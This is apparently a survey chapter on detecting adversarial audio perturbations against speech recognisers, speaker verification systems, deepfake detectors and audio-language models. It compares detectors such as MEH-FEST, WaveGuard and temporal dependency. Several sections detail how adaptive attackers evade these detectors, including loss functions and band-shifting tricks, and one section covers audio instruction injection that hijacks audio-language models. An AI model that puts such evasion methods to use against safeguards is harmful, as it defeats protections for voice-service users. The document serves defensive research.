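Most published detectors have been tested only against attackers who were trying to fool the recogniser and ignored the detector. Detection often looks easy in these tests because the attackers had no reason to hide signs of the attack. Their searches change a sample whenever that lowers the loss, even where real speech has almost no energy, and this leaves traces in the sound. The searches also tend to stop when the target phrase scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, which leaves traces in the recogniser's output.

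### Energy where speech has none

Speech is weak above 7,000 Hz, and weaker still in the pauses between words. Attacks that follow the sign of the gradient still add energy there, because they change samples in pauses as much as those in vowels. The signs tend to follow no simple pattern, so the perturbation resembles white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. Perturbations from black-box attacks may resemble white noise even more closely, since they are built from random trials.

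*On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (Chen, 2022) presents a detector based on this observation, called MEH-FEST for "minimum energy in high frequencies for short time". It protects speaker verification systems, which score how well a recording matches an enrolled user's voice and accept it if the score is high enough. The attackers in Chen's tests use a method called FAKEBOB, starting from a recording of someone other than the enrolled user. They can see the score and know what score they need, but they don't know the model's parameters or anything about the detector. They estimate a gradient from the scores, then shift each audio sample up or down according to the gradient's sign, keeping every change within a limit ε.

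MEH-FEST is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that nobody has altered the recording. The alternative is that it contains a perturbation, whether or not the attack worked. The test statistic is

E = min over frames m of ( Σ |S(k, m)|², summed over frequencies k from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz )

where S(k, m) is the recording's Fourier transform at frequency k in frame m. The detector rejects the null hypothesis when E exceeds a threshold D, which Chen sets from trusted recordings:

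D = mean of E + 3 × standard deviation of E

Taking the minimum finds a moment when nobody is speaking, so the method needs no separate speech detector. In one of Chen's examples, the attack raised E by a factor of about 250, from 0.0000077 to 0.0019, although the original and adversarial waveforms look almost identical when plotted.

Chen also derived how loud a perturbation must be for the detector to detect it. A silent frame contains only the perturbation. If the perturbation is white noise with variance σ², each frequency contributes about 150σ² on average, and the 33 frequencies in the band together contribute about 4,940σ². The quietest of the 492 frames in an average recording has about 2,057σ². The threshold D was 0.000152, so the detector should catch most perturbations with a σ above 0.000272, or about 9 units on the 16-bit scale. With its recommended limit of about 66 units, FAKEBOB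 produced a typical level of about 51 units in the quietest frame.

The results matched this prediction. The detector missed 1 of 1,872 attacks on one type of verification system, and that attack had not fooled the system. The detector caught every attack on a second type of system.

The false-alarm rate is less certain. Chen set the threshold on 480 clean recordings and tested it on another 120. None exceeded it, though the highest, at 0.000151, came very close. Zero false alarms in 120 recordings is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. E can't be negative, and its standard deviation was almost as large as its mean, so its distribution probably has a long upper tail. The true rate is therefore probably higher than the roughly one in 740 that a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would give for a normal distribution. All the recordings also came from audiobooks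 read by nine people.

To check the formula, Chen added white noise to all 600 recordings and found that E rose as predicted. This also shows that E can't distinguish an attack from a hissing microphone. Chen assumes that the attacker's recording starts out about as clean as a legitimate one. A service that takes calls from cheap headsets can't rely on that. Traditional telephone audio, at 8,000 samples a second, contains nothing above 4,000 Hz, so the detector would need a different frequency band for it.

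Other attacks put more of their energy at lower frequencies. In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) tested a detector on a genetic attack that Alzantot and colleagues had published a year earlier. The attack targets a small network that recognises single words such as "yes" and "no". The detector processes each clip in six ways, including MP3 compression, two kinds of speech compression, and a filter that keeps only the main speech frequencies. It raises an alarm if at least two of the six change the predicted word. It caught 91.2% of 900 attacked clips with a precision of 93.5%, which implies false alarms on about 6% of 900 clean clips.

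Rajaratnam and colleagues compared the attacks the detector had caught with those it had missed. The attack had raised a clip's average frequency by a mean of 1,176 Hz in the detected examples and 988 Hz in the undetected ones. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard deviations were 590 and 464 Hz, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The frequency filter alone changed the prediction for only 40.6% of the attacked clips. In most of the others, the part of the perturbation within the speech band was presumably enough to fool the network.

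An attacker might avoid detection by keeping the perturbation within the frequencies of speech, though people would hear it more easily there. Attacks based on masking already hide most of their energy under the speech, so a detector that analyzes the pauses should find less of it.

### Outputs that change too easily

A clear recording of the word "yes" is usually far from the point where a recogniser would transcribe it as "no". An attacked recording has often only just crossed that point, so a small disturbance can push it back, as faint noise did with Carlini and Wagner's examples.

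Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured this on the same single-word network and attack. They added random noise in steps of 50 units until the predicted word changed, and treated clips that needed little noise as suspicious. They repeated this with noise of all frequencies and with noise in each of four bands, then trained a classifier on the five results. Noise below 2,000 Hz separated attacked from clean clips better than noise above 6,000 Hz. High frequencies are a good place to look for a perturbation in the sound, but adding noise there is less useful for detection, probably because the network makes little use of them. The method is slow because every step requires another run of the network.

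*Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (Park, Ji and Kim, 2021) avoids the extra runs by adding noise to DeepSpeech's logits, its raw scores for each character in a frame. The gap between the two highest scores was mostly between 4 and 6 in attacked recordings, but it varied more in clean ones and was often larger, up to about 10. Park and colleagues suspect that the original speech keeps the gap small, because the recording still has to sound like its original words while the network outputs different ones. The search also helps keep the gap small, since Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, for example, doesn't reward widening it.

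The detector adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every score and decodes the result again. This noise reverses the order of two characters about 12% of the time if their scores are 5 points apart, and about 0.9% of the time if they are 10 points apart. Over the 250 frames of a five-second clip, a 5-point gap gives about 30 reversals and a 10-point gap about 2. In one example, a clean transcript changed only from "fresh nell" to "fresh gnell", while an attacked one changed from "is advers" to "iesi hiayof vverse". The detector raises an alarm if the character error rate between the original and noisy transcripts, averaged over four rounds of noise, exceeds 60%.

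A defender can also measure the recogniser's uncertainty without disturbing anything. Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, used entropy, which is low when one output has nearly all the probability and high when several share it:

H = −Σ p · ln p

The entropy is 0.11 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.03 for probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The detector scores a recording by the highest entropy of any frame and compares that score with a normal distribution fitted to the scores of 1,000 clean recordings. It classifies a recording with an improbable score as an attack, so it needs no examples of attacks to learn from.

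They tested this on a recogniser of spoken digits. Its standard network separated attacked from clean speech with an area under the curve of 0.989, which rose to 0.997 when they lowered the limit on the perturbation from 0.05 to 0.02. A quieter attack probably has less room to make the network confident. MEH-FEST, by contrast, works less well as the perturbation gets quieter, so the two kinds of detector might complement each other.

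Digits are an easy case, with only 95 possible outputs per frame. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) extended the idea to seven recognisers of English, German, Italian and Mandarin, with vocabularies of up to 21,128 tokens. Besides entropy, they measured the highest, lowest and median probabilities at each step. They also measured how much the probabilities changed between steps, because speech changes gradually and a perturbation can make the output jump. The mean area under the curve was 0.99 for distinguishing attacked speech from clean speech, and 0.97 for distinguishing it from noisy speech. The second comparison is more useful because ordinary noise also makes recognisers uncertain.

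The trace may also lie deeper in the network. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, recorded how strongly each unit in one layer responded to several hundred clean recordings. For a new recording, each unit gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of clean recordings that activated it at least as strongly. The detector then looks for the group of units that is most surprising as a whole, a technique called subset scanning. There are far too many groups to check, but the best one always consists of the k units with the smallest p-values, for some k. In their algorithm, the score of such a group reduces to

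k · ln(1 ÷ largest p-value in the group)

For a layer of 1,000 units, the p-values of a clean recording should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a best score of about 368. If an attack activated 500 units so strongly that their p-values were all 0.2 or lower, the score would be at least 805.

The method worked well on DeepSpeech, but only in one layer. With audiobook speech, that layer gave an area under the curve of 0.982, while three others gave 0.568, 0.527 and 0.038. A score of 0.038 is far below chance, so in that layer the attacked recordings looked more normal than the clean ones. Akinwande and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but someone still has to choose the layer, and that seems hard to do without examples of attacks.

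The table lists the test conditions for these detectors. The genetic attack on DeepSpeech is by Taori and colleagues, and the loudspeaker attack comes from *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*.

| Detector | System and attack | Clips tested (attacked, clean) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise flooding | Single-word network, genetic attack | 856, 900 | 93.5% caught, about 8% false alarms |
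| Logit noising | DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 500, 500 | 100% caught, no false alarms |
| Logit noising | DeepSpeech, genetic attack | 500, 500 | 100% caught, no false alarms |
| Logit noising | DeepSpeech, loudspeaker attack | 500, 500 | 98.6% caught, 0.6% false alarms |
| Output entropy | Digit recogniser, projected gradient descent | 1,000, 1,000 | Area 0.978 to 0.998 |
| DistriBlock | Seven recognisers, targeted attacks | 100, 100 per test | Mean area 0.99 |
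| Subset scanning | DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner's attack | 90, 200 per test | Area 0.97 to 0.98 in the best layer |
| Subset scanning | Lingvo, attack based on masking | 100, 100 | Area 0.755 in the best layer |

Logit noising has the best figures, but Park and colleagues chose its settings using other examples of two of the attacks in the table. The last four rows have no false-alarm rate.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

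Newer detectors mostly look for the same fragility but disturb the input in other ways. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, add faint random noise to an input and measure how much the outputs of selected neurons change, which can expose an unstable input even if the final answer stays the same. They report close to 100% accuracy in most of their detection tests, which covered images and speaker recognition. In the image tests, these outputs changed more for some clean pictures than for some attacked ones. Instability alone therefore wasn't quite enough, so they trained a classifier on examples of attacks.

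*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that runs the recogniser on the same unmodified audio in one 32-bit and two 16-bit number formats, then compares the three transcripts. A perturbation computed with one kind of rounding often fails with another, while clean speech should give nearly the same text each time. Pizarro and colleagues describe the method's detection as competitive. It needs no retraining or access to the network's internal values.

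However, changing the format can change the transcript of clean speech. It made almost no difference to ten of the twelve English recognisers tested, including all three versions of Whisper. But one recogniser with recurrent layers went from a word error rate of 2.92% in one 16-bit format to 5.75% in the other, and the share of sentences with at least one mistake rose from 32% to 59%. The detector would probably flag a good deal of ordinary speech on that system.

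Several recent detectors for speaker verification use a generative model, called a purifier, to try to remove any perturbation from a recording, then compare the verification scores before and after. The score of a clean recording should hardly change, and the score of an attacked one should drop. *MDD* (2025) works this way and sets its threshold using only clean recordings. For a target of 1% false alarms and 1,000 clean recordings, the threshold is the lowest value that at most ten of them exceed. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) sets thresholds in the same way for several purifiers and finds that most of them detect a 50-step gradient attack well. For audio-language models, Chen and colleagues look for signs of an attack in the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input.

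A threshold based on clean recordings can be set without guessing the attack, which is an advantage over most of the 2018 methods. But it fixes the false-alarm rate only for speech similar to those recordings. If they came from a quiet studio, the rate could be much higher on a busy street.

### Signatures learned from known attacks

A neural network trained on clean and attacked recordings can learn to recognize an attack without anyone specifying what traces the attack leaves. Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, trained one on cepstral coefficients. Their first dataset had 900 examples of Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech and 900 clean recordings. The second had 1,800 examples of the genetic attack on the single-word network and 1,800 clean recordings. They kept a quarter of each dataset for testing.

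| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack | 99.3% |
| Genetic attack | Genetic attack | 98.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | Genetic attack | 82.1% |
| Genetic attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack | 48.8% |
| Both | Carlini and Wagner's attack | 95.5% |
| Both | Genetic attack | 96.4% |

A detector trained on the genetic attack did little or no better against the other attack than guessing, which would give 50%. The network seems to have learned to recognize traces of a particular search procedure. When the attack stayed the same, its accuracy was over 99% even for target sentences of a length missing from its training data. The datasets also differ in their speakers and clip lengths, which probably explains some of the drop between attacks.

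The white-box attack was slightly easier to detect than the genetic attack, even though its perturbations were quieter. Samizade and colleagues think this is because the white-box perturbations have distinctive patterns, while the genetic attack's are more like everyday noise. A detector based on loudness would detect the genetic attack more easily.

In *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tried to identify attacks as well as detect them, since the method used might reveal something about the attacker. Their network reduces a recording to ten numbers, which they call an attack signature. On a speaker identification task, it sorted recordings into eight kinds of attack and a clean class with 90.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the clean recordings. A related network that estimated the size of the perturbation misclassified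 1.5% of attacks at 40 dB as clean speech, but 20.3% of the quieter attacks at 60 dB. Few attacks were that quiet and still fooled the target system.

They then removed every version of one attack, Carlini and Wagner's, from the training data. Given two recordings, the system had to decide whether both contained the same attack. Its equal error rate was 12.6% for attacks it had seen in training and 41.5% for those it had not, where chance is 50%. In another test, it had to pick out unfamiliar attacks from a mixture of familiar ones and clean speech, with an equal error rate of 37.3%. The rate fell to 19% when the mixture contained no clean speech. The paper's abstract gives only the 19%, which applies only if another detector has already done most of the job by removing every clean recording.

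The signatures also transferred poorly to speech recognition. Without retraining, the network classified about half of the attacked files as clean. Villalba and colleagues then retrained its last stage on 100 recordings from the new task and tested it on 1,900 others. The retrained network recognised only 31.2% of the clean recordings as clean, so it would have raised false alarms on the rest.

A detector can be trained on more attacks, or it can learn only what clean speech is like and flag whatever differs from it. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) takes the second approach to catch unfamiliar attacks on speaker verification. It also introduces a dataset that includes both digital attacks and attacks played through loudspeakers, so detectors can be tested on both.

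### Nine catches and 20,000 false alarms

The earlier example assumed 100 attacks among a million recordings. If there were only 10, a voice service using a detector that catches 93% of attacks, with the same 2% false-alarm rate, would catch about 9 and get about 20,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 2,150 would be real. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need about 167 hours, and neither of the 2018 detectors achieved a false-alarm rate as low as 2%.

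Catching all 10 attacks would barely change this. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real. Researchers would need to test about 300,000 clean recordings without a false alarm to be reasonably confident of a rate that low, and the clean sets in the first table had between 100 and 1,000 recordings.

If two detectors made independent mistakes, acting only when both raise an alarm would cut the false alarms from 20,000 to about 400 and still catch 8 or 9 of the attacks. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The single-word network that Rajaratnam and colleagues studied correctly identified 92.7% of the clean clips that passed their detector, but only 40.4% of those the detector wrongly flagged. Unclear speech, like an attacked recording, is close to the boundary between two words, so detectors that look for unstable output will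 tend to flag the same clips. The false alarms would fall mostly on people whose speech the recogniser already transcribes badly. Pairing an output-based detector with one that examines the sound, such as MEH-FEST, should make the errors more independent, though a noisy line could still set off both.

The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on how the service responds to an alarm. A service might tolerate a rate of 2% if it only asks callers to repeat a command, but it could not if each alarm locked a customer out of their account.

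### What a fixed attack leaves untested

A test against a fixed attack can show that the attack leaves a trace, but not whether any attack that fools the recogniser must leave it or whether it only comes from how the attacker searched. The small gap between the best and second-best scores might come from the search. Attackers could keep searching after the target phrase appears until it outscores the alternatives by a wide margin, though the perturbation would probably get louder. Park and colleagues think this would be difficult and computationally demanding, but they did not try it.

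Attackers can also remove the trace a detector relies on without trying to evade detection. Park and colleagues tested an older detector that filters the audio and checks whether the transcript changes, a principle later used in WaveGuard. It caught all 500 examples of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but missed 493 of 500 examples of the loudspeaker attack. The loudspeaker attack had to survive echo and a limited range of frequencies, so its designers had optimised it over many simulated rooms with a similar filter in place. Its perturbations therefore usually survived the detector's filter too. Temporal dependency, a detector that compares the transcript of part of a clip with that of the whole, missed more than half of the loudspeaker examples.

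Testing on a weak version of an attack can also make a detector look better than it is. Akinwande and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's search for 100 steps, while the original allowed up to 5,000. This left few steps for making the perturbation quieter, so the attacks in their DeepSpeech test were probably louder than necessary.

Even the loudness limit can determine whether an attack is detected. In Chen's tests, MEH-FEST missed only one attack at limits from 0.005 down to 0.0005. When Chen halved the lowest limit to 0.00025, about 8 units on the 16-bit scale, it missed 93.16% of the attacks. The formula had predicted this, since the typical level in the quietest frame fell to about 6 units, below the 9 needed for detection. The lower limit also reduced the attackers' success rate from 61.47% to 42.06% and made the search take about 45% longer. Chen then added faint noise to the incoming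 audio, which cut the success rate to 7.35% and raised the verification system's equal error rate only from 6.20% to 6.63%. However, the attackers had computed those perturbations on a system without the added noise.

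## Detectors tested on attackers who know of them

In the tests described so far, most attackers ignored the detector when computing their perturbations. An attacker who knows how a service checks its audio can run the same check at every step of the search and keep only perturbations that pass it. When researchers tested detectors this way, some failed against perturbations barely louder than before, while others forced the attacker to make them about 30 dB louder.

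### Why a quiet perturbation is fragile

Most attacks use the quietest perturbation that works, which puts the audio just past the decision boundary, where the recogniser switches from one transcript to another. A small disturbance therefore undoes an attack far more easily than it changes the transcript of clean speech. An attacker can guard against this by moving the audio further past the boundary, but that requires a louder perturbation.

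In the simple linear model used earlier, with 80,000 weights of 0.001 or −0.001, cancelling a clean clip's score of 570 took a change of about 7.1 units per sample. If a detector adds random noise with a typical level of 100 units, the score typically moves up or down by 28. That is far too little to flip the clean clip, but it flips about half of the attacked clips that stopped at the boundary. To withstand noise that moves the score three times as far as usual, the attacker needs a margin of 85, which takes another 1.1 units per sample and makes the perturbation only 1.2 dB louder.

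Real recognisers aren't linear, and the margin requires a louder perturbation than it would in a linear one. On DeepSpeech, the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder to survive faint random noise and 15 dB louder to survive MP3 compression. The type of disturbance also matters. Random noise mostly cancels out, but if a distortion deletes the components that carry the perturbation, the attacker has to build a new one from those that remain.

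### Comparing half a recording with the whole

In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) transcribe the first part of a recording on its own and compare the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two should nearly match if the speech is clean. In one of their examples, the full transcript was "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half alone gave "then good bye said the raps".

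A perturbation tends to work only when the model is given the whole clip. The attacked version of DeepSpeech processes audio both forwards and backwards, so its output for an early frame depends partly on later samples. When a clip was perturbed to produce "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", DeepSpeech transcribed the first half alone as "he goes cancer".

The detector was tested on Carlini and Wagner's attack, using 50 clips from each of two datasets. Its area under the curve was 0.936 on one dataset and 0.930 on the other, compared with 0.712 and 0.645 for a small neural network trained directly on clean and attacked clips.

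Yang and colleagues then tried to beat their own detector in three ways. When they perturbed only the first half of a recording, the attack succeeded 2% of the time. When they attacked the two halves separately and joined them, the joined recording gave a different transcript from the halves. Their best attempt put both requirements into the loss:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · (ℓ(whole recording, t) + ℓ(first part, first part of t))

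This attack worked fairly well against a detector that always cut the recording in the middle, lowering the area to 0.607. It worked badly when the detector cut at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through, with an area of 0.889, or 0.785 if the attacker had prepared for three different cuts. Yang and colleagues concluded that the detector could resist attackers who knew how it worked.

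Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues doubted this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) because the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the loudness of the perturbation, which suggested that the attack was at fault.

They repeated the attack with almost the same loss but implemented it more carefully. They matched the first part of the recording to the beginning of the target phrase, using as many characters as the recogniser currently output for that part. Matching it to the current transcript of the whole recording would have made the two halves of the loss conflict. They lowered the loudness limit only after a perturbation had fooled both the recogniser and the detector. They also optimised for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% at once, and found that the attack then worked for the cuts in between.

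Every attack produced the target phrase and evaded the detector with random cuts. The median peak of the perturbation rose from 41 units to 46, or by 1 dB. The code for the original attack wasn't public, so Tramèr and colleagues could not establish why that attack had failed.

Some attacks fool the detector without being adapted to it. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) presents one meant to help dissidents escape mass surveillance, for which any wrong transcript is enough. It splits speech into frequency components and removes the weakest, which recognisers rely on but people hardly miss. In a test on Google's speech service with 266 attacked and 534 clean clips, temporal dependency scored an area under the curve of only 0.527, where 0.5 is chance. The test left out the 20% of attacked clips for which Google returned no text. This favoured the detector, which would have passed those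 clips as clean because two empty transcripts always agree.

This attack doesn't hide a sentence that cutting the recording could break up. The recogniser probably makes much the same mistakes on half the recording as on the whole, so the transcripts are wrong but consistent with each other.

### WaveGuard and the choice of distortion

The detector in *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) distorts the whole recording and transcribes both the original and the distorted version. It raises an alarm if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold. It works with any recogniser, but the service has to transcribe every recording twice.

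They tried five distortions. Three are simple: rounding each sample to 6 bits, reducing the sampling rate to 6,000 a second and restoring it, and weakening very low and very high frequencies. The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. Mel inversion reduces the recording to an 80-band mel spectrogram, which discards the phase (the exact alignment of the sound waves), and estimates a new waveform from it. Linear predictive coding treats a voice as a source, the vocal cords, followed by a filter, the mouth and throat. It predicts each sample from the previous 20:

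x(n) = a₁·x(n − 1) + a₂·x(n − 2) + … + a₂₀·x(n − 20) + e(n)

The detector keeps the filter coefficients a and replaces the remainder e with random noise. A perturbation survives only if it changes the coefficients, which means changing the speech sounds.

Nearly all the distortions worked against attackers who ignored the detector. The area under the curve was 0.99 or 1.00 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.00 for the attack based on masking. It was at least 0.93 even for the version that Qin and colleagues made robust to room echo. Untargeted universal perturbations were harder to detect, at 0.91 to 0.97, because their wrong transcripts stay closer to the original words.

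Hussain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the distortion g:

minimise c · ‖δ‖² + ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ(g(x + δ), t), with a limit on the largest sample in δ

The straight-through estimator defeated rounding and filtering. It failed on mel inversion and linear predictive coding, so the attack used differentiable versions of both. The table gives the results on DeepSpeech, where the attack averaged −45.3 dB with no defense in place.

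| Distortion | Starting limit on δ | Area, unaware attacker | Area, aware attacker | Relative loudness, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 500 | 1.00 | 0.45 | −44.1 dB |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 500 | 0.99 | 0.11 | −36.7 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −32.7 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 500 | 1.00 | 0.94 | −29.4 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −23.5 dB |
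| Linear predictive coding | 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.21 | −16.7 dB |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 1.00 | 0.97 | −29.4 dB |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.92 | −23.5 dB |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.48 | −15.1 dB |

To evade the detector, the attacker had to make the perturbation louder than on the undefended system, by about 1 dB for filtering, 9 dB for rounding and 13 dB for the lower sampling rate. The other two distortions required an increase of 29 to 30 dB, at which the perturbation peaks at 15% to 18% of the recording's own peak. Hussain and colleagues recommend mel inversion for services with many legitimate users, because it caught the most attacks at very low false-alarm rates.

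An area well below 0.5 means that the attacked recordings gave more consistent transcripts than the clean ones. A defender could therefore flag recordings whose transcripts agree perfectly, until attackers learned to aim for a normal amount of disagreement.

Hussain and colleagues say the attack needs so much distortion because it has to get every part of the sentence right in both versions of the audio, while an attack on an image classifier needs only one label. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack on temporal dependency had to control the full transcript and three partial ones, and it added only 1 dB of distortion. How much of the audio survives the detector's transformation seems to matter more. Mel inversion and linear predictive coding keep little except the broad shape of the speech, so the attacker has to change that shape, and people can hear the difference.

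The attack may also have been too weak. With the limit at 500 units, only 34% of the attacks on mel inversion produced the target phrase even on the undistorted recording, although an attack on the undefended system needed only 81 units. The search gave both parts of the loss equal weight and may have got stuck while minimizing both at once. A better search might succeed with less noise, so 30 dB is best read as an upper limit.

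*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* tested several purifiers against informed attackers, who optimised their attacks through them. The verification system's equal error rate ranged from 9.35% to 53.30% depending on the purifier, compared with 69.35% under attack with no purifier.

The same perturbations often failed on the unprotected system. Those that raised the error rate to 53.30% with one purifier produced an error rate of only 1.20% without it. Although this experiment tested purification rather than detection, it suggests that comparing the scores before and after purification adds some protection. An attacker who fools the system only when the purifier is used leaves a large gap between the two scores. To close that gap, the attacker has to fool the system both with and without the purifier.

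### Traces that people cannot hear

All the detectors above look for unstable outputs. Travers and colleagues point out that a defender can also check each stage of the processing that turns sound into the model's input. A perturbation that no listener notices may still break a rule that software can easily check, so they argue that inaudibility alone is the wrong goal for an attacker. For example, their low-pass filter undid most of an attack hidden above 7,000 Hz.

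Another check tests whether the Fourier transform is symmetric. The transform of any real sound has two mirror-image halves, and some speaker-identification software keeps both. An attacker who directly alters the spectrogram changes each half independently, which breaks the symmetry. Travers and colleagues could detect this with one line of code. An attacker can restore the symmetry, but this takes a larger perturbation and more computation. Attacks on the waveform preserve the symmetry automatically.

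Travers and colleagues call an attack surreptitious if it gets past both the listeners and the software checks. To build one, they rewarded the search for misidentifying the speaker and penalised it for changing the spectrogram:

maximise λ · (loss for the correct speaker) − (1 − λ) · (size of the change in the spectrogram)

The test used a system that identified 2,484 speakers. When the attack had cut accuracy to 40%, the penalty had halved the change in the spectrogram but made the change in the waveform 1.25 times as large, an increase of about 2 dB. A λ of 0.25 worked best, while 0.75 made the change in the spectrogram larger than with no penalty. The benefit also disappeared once the perturbation's peak exceeded about 33 units on the 16-bit scale.

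The result shows how much fainter the trace left for a detector is, but not how many attacks any particular detector would miss. Other parts of the study favour the defender. Tramèr and colleagues had beaten several image detectors by making the altered picture resemble a different one inside the network. Applied to speech, the same method needed a much larger perturbation than an ordinary attack. Travers and colleagues also found that surreptitious attacks are much harder to build without access to the processing stages, because the attacker then has to guess what the defender can see.

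### Attention as a warning sign

Audio-language models can give different reasonable answers to the same question, so there is no fixed transcript to compare. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted several detectors to their own attack, which makes its perturbation sound like reverberation.

The simplest method was to ask the model whether its answer fitted the user's request. This caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean recordings. It almost never detected attacks that made the model refuse a request or say that it couldn't hear the audio, because such answers look like ordinary replies. Warning the model in advance, with examples of injected instructions, lowered the success rate of most kinds of attack by less than 7 percentage points.

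They also hid some of the audio tokens and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from p to q:

D = Σ p · ln(p/q) + Σ q · ln(q/p)

For example, if masking changes the probabilities of two possible words from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, D is 0.54. The area under the curve was between 0.71 and 0.85, depending on how many tokens were masked, with equal error rates of 21% to 36%. Four of WaveGuard's distortions, scored the same way, had areas under the curve below 0.6.

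These results show a limit of the brittleness argument, which applies to perturbations optimised only until they first succeed. Chen and colleagues optimised theirs to work whatever the user asked, which probably pushed them well past the boundary. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that the distortions failed to remove the reverberation and that output probabilities are an unstable signal. Their test wasn't entirely fair to WaveGuard, because they replaced its comparison of transcripts with a measure it wasn't designed for and left out mel inversion, which had held up best on DeepSpeech.

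Attention inside the model was a better signal. A hijacked model gives unusually high attention to the recording and too little to the user's instructions. For each answer, Chen and colleagues subtracted the attention to the instructions from the attention to the audio in every layer of the network. They compressed the resulting list of numbers and trained a linear classifier on it. Its precision was 0.98, and its recall, the share of attacks it caught, was 0.93.

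They then tested the detector against an attacker who knew about this check. Their attack normally pushes the model to attend to the recording, and the adapted version pushed less hard. Precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, so the detector missed 31% of the attacks instead of 7%. The attack's success rate dropped by at most 10 percentage points.

Precision also fell. With equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings, the figures imply that false alarms rose from about 2% to 8%. A change in the attack can't make an unchanged detector flag more clean recordings, so Chen and colleagues probably retrained the classifier on the adapted attacks. If so, it missed nearly a third of them despite being trained on similar ones. The adaptation only turned down one setting, so an attacker who included the classifier in the loss function might evade it more often.

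### Moving out of a protected band

Attackers can also use perturbations to fool deepfake detectors, which separate synthetic speech from real speech. In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a detector on Whisper. During training they perturbed the frequencies from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz, where speech synthesisers leave many of their artefacts, so that the detector would rely less on fragile details there.

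An attacker who knows this can put the whole perturbation below 4,000 Hz. The table gives equal error rates for an ordinary Whisper detector and for the full system, which also combined features in a new way.

| Attack | Limit on the perturbation | Ordinary detector | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.19% | 0.53% |
| Gradient attack, all frequencies | 0.002 | 11.42% | 3.81% |
| Gradient attack, below 4,000 Hz only | 0.005 | 22.10% | 7.93% |

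The attack below 4,000 Hz did about twice as much damage, but its limit was also two and a half times as high, so the table doesn't show how much the change of band contributed. An attacker loses little by avoiding the protected band, because about 60 of Whisper's 80 mel bands lie below it. The full system still made about a third as many errors as the ordinary one, so it also protected against attacks outside the band used in training.

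Cui and colleagues changed the mel spectrogram directly. A real attacker would have to find a waveform that produces the same changes, which may be harder.

### Certain failure or a higher price

These results could mean that detection always fails eventually. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, most of them already tested against informed attackers, and got around all thirteen. If there is no limit on the perturbation, detection is certain to fail, because the attacker could replace the clip with a clear recording of someone speaking the target phrase. That recording is as stable as any other speech and would pass both the temporal dependency test and WaveGuard.

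Attacks should be judged by how far the attacker has to move from the original recording towards a command that anyone can hear, not by success alone. Temporal dependency and simple filtering added only about 1 dB to the change required, while mel inversion added up to 30 dB. Dompteur, which deletes sound before recognition, stopped nearly all informed attacks at its strictest settings. The methods that are hardest to evade remove information that the recogniser can do without. Distorting the audio and checking whether the outputs agree seems to add little protection unless the distortion also removes such information.

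The second reading, that detection makes attacks harder, therefore fits the evidence better. But published estimates of the added difficulty tend to fall as attacks improve. Yang and colleagues also attacked a recogniser that rounded each sample to a multiple of 256. Their attacker changed samples only in steps of 256, and the perturbation on one dataset rose from about −36 dB to −9 dB, an increase of 26 dB. Hussain and colleagues defeated much coarser rounding, in steps of 1,024, with an increase of only 9 dB, by letting the search make small changes that tip a sample over to the next step. Their attack succeeded somewhat less often, at 81% on the rounded audio, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 17 dB.

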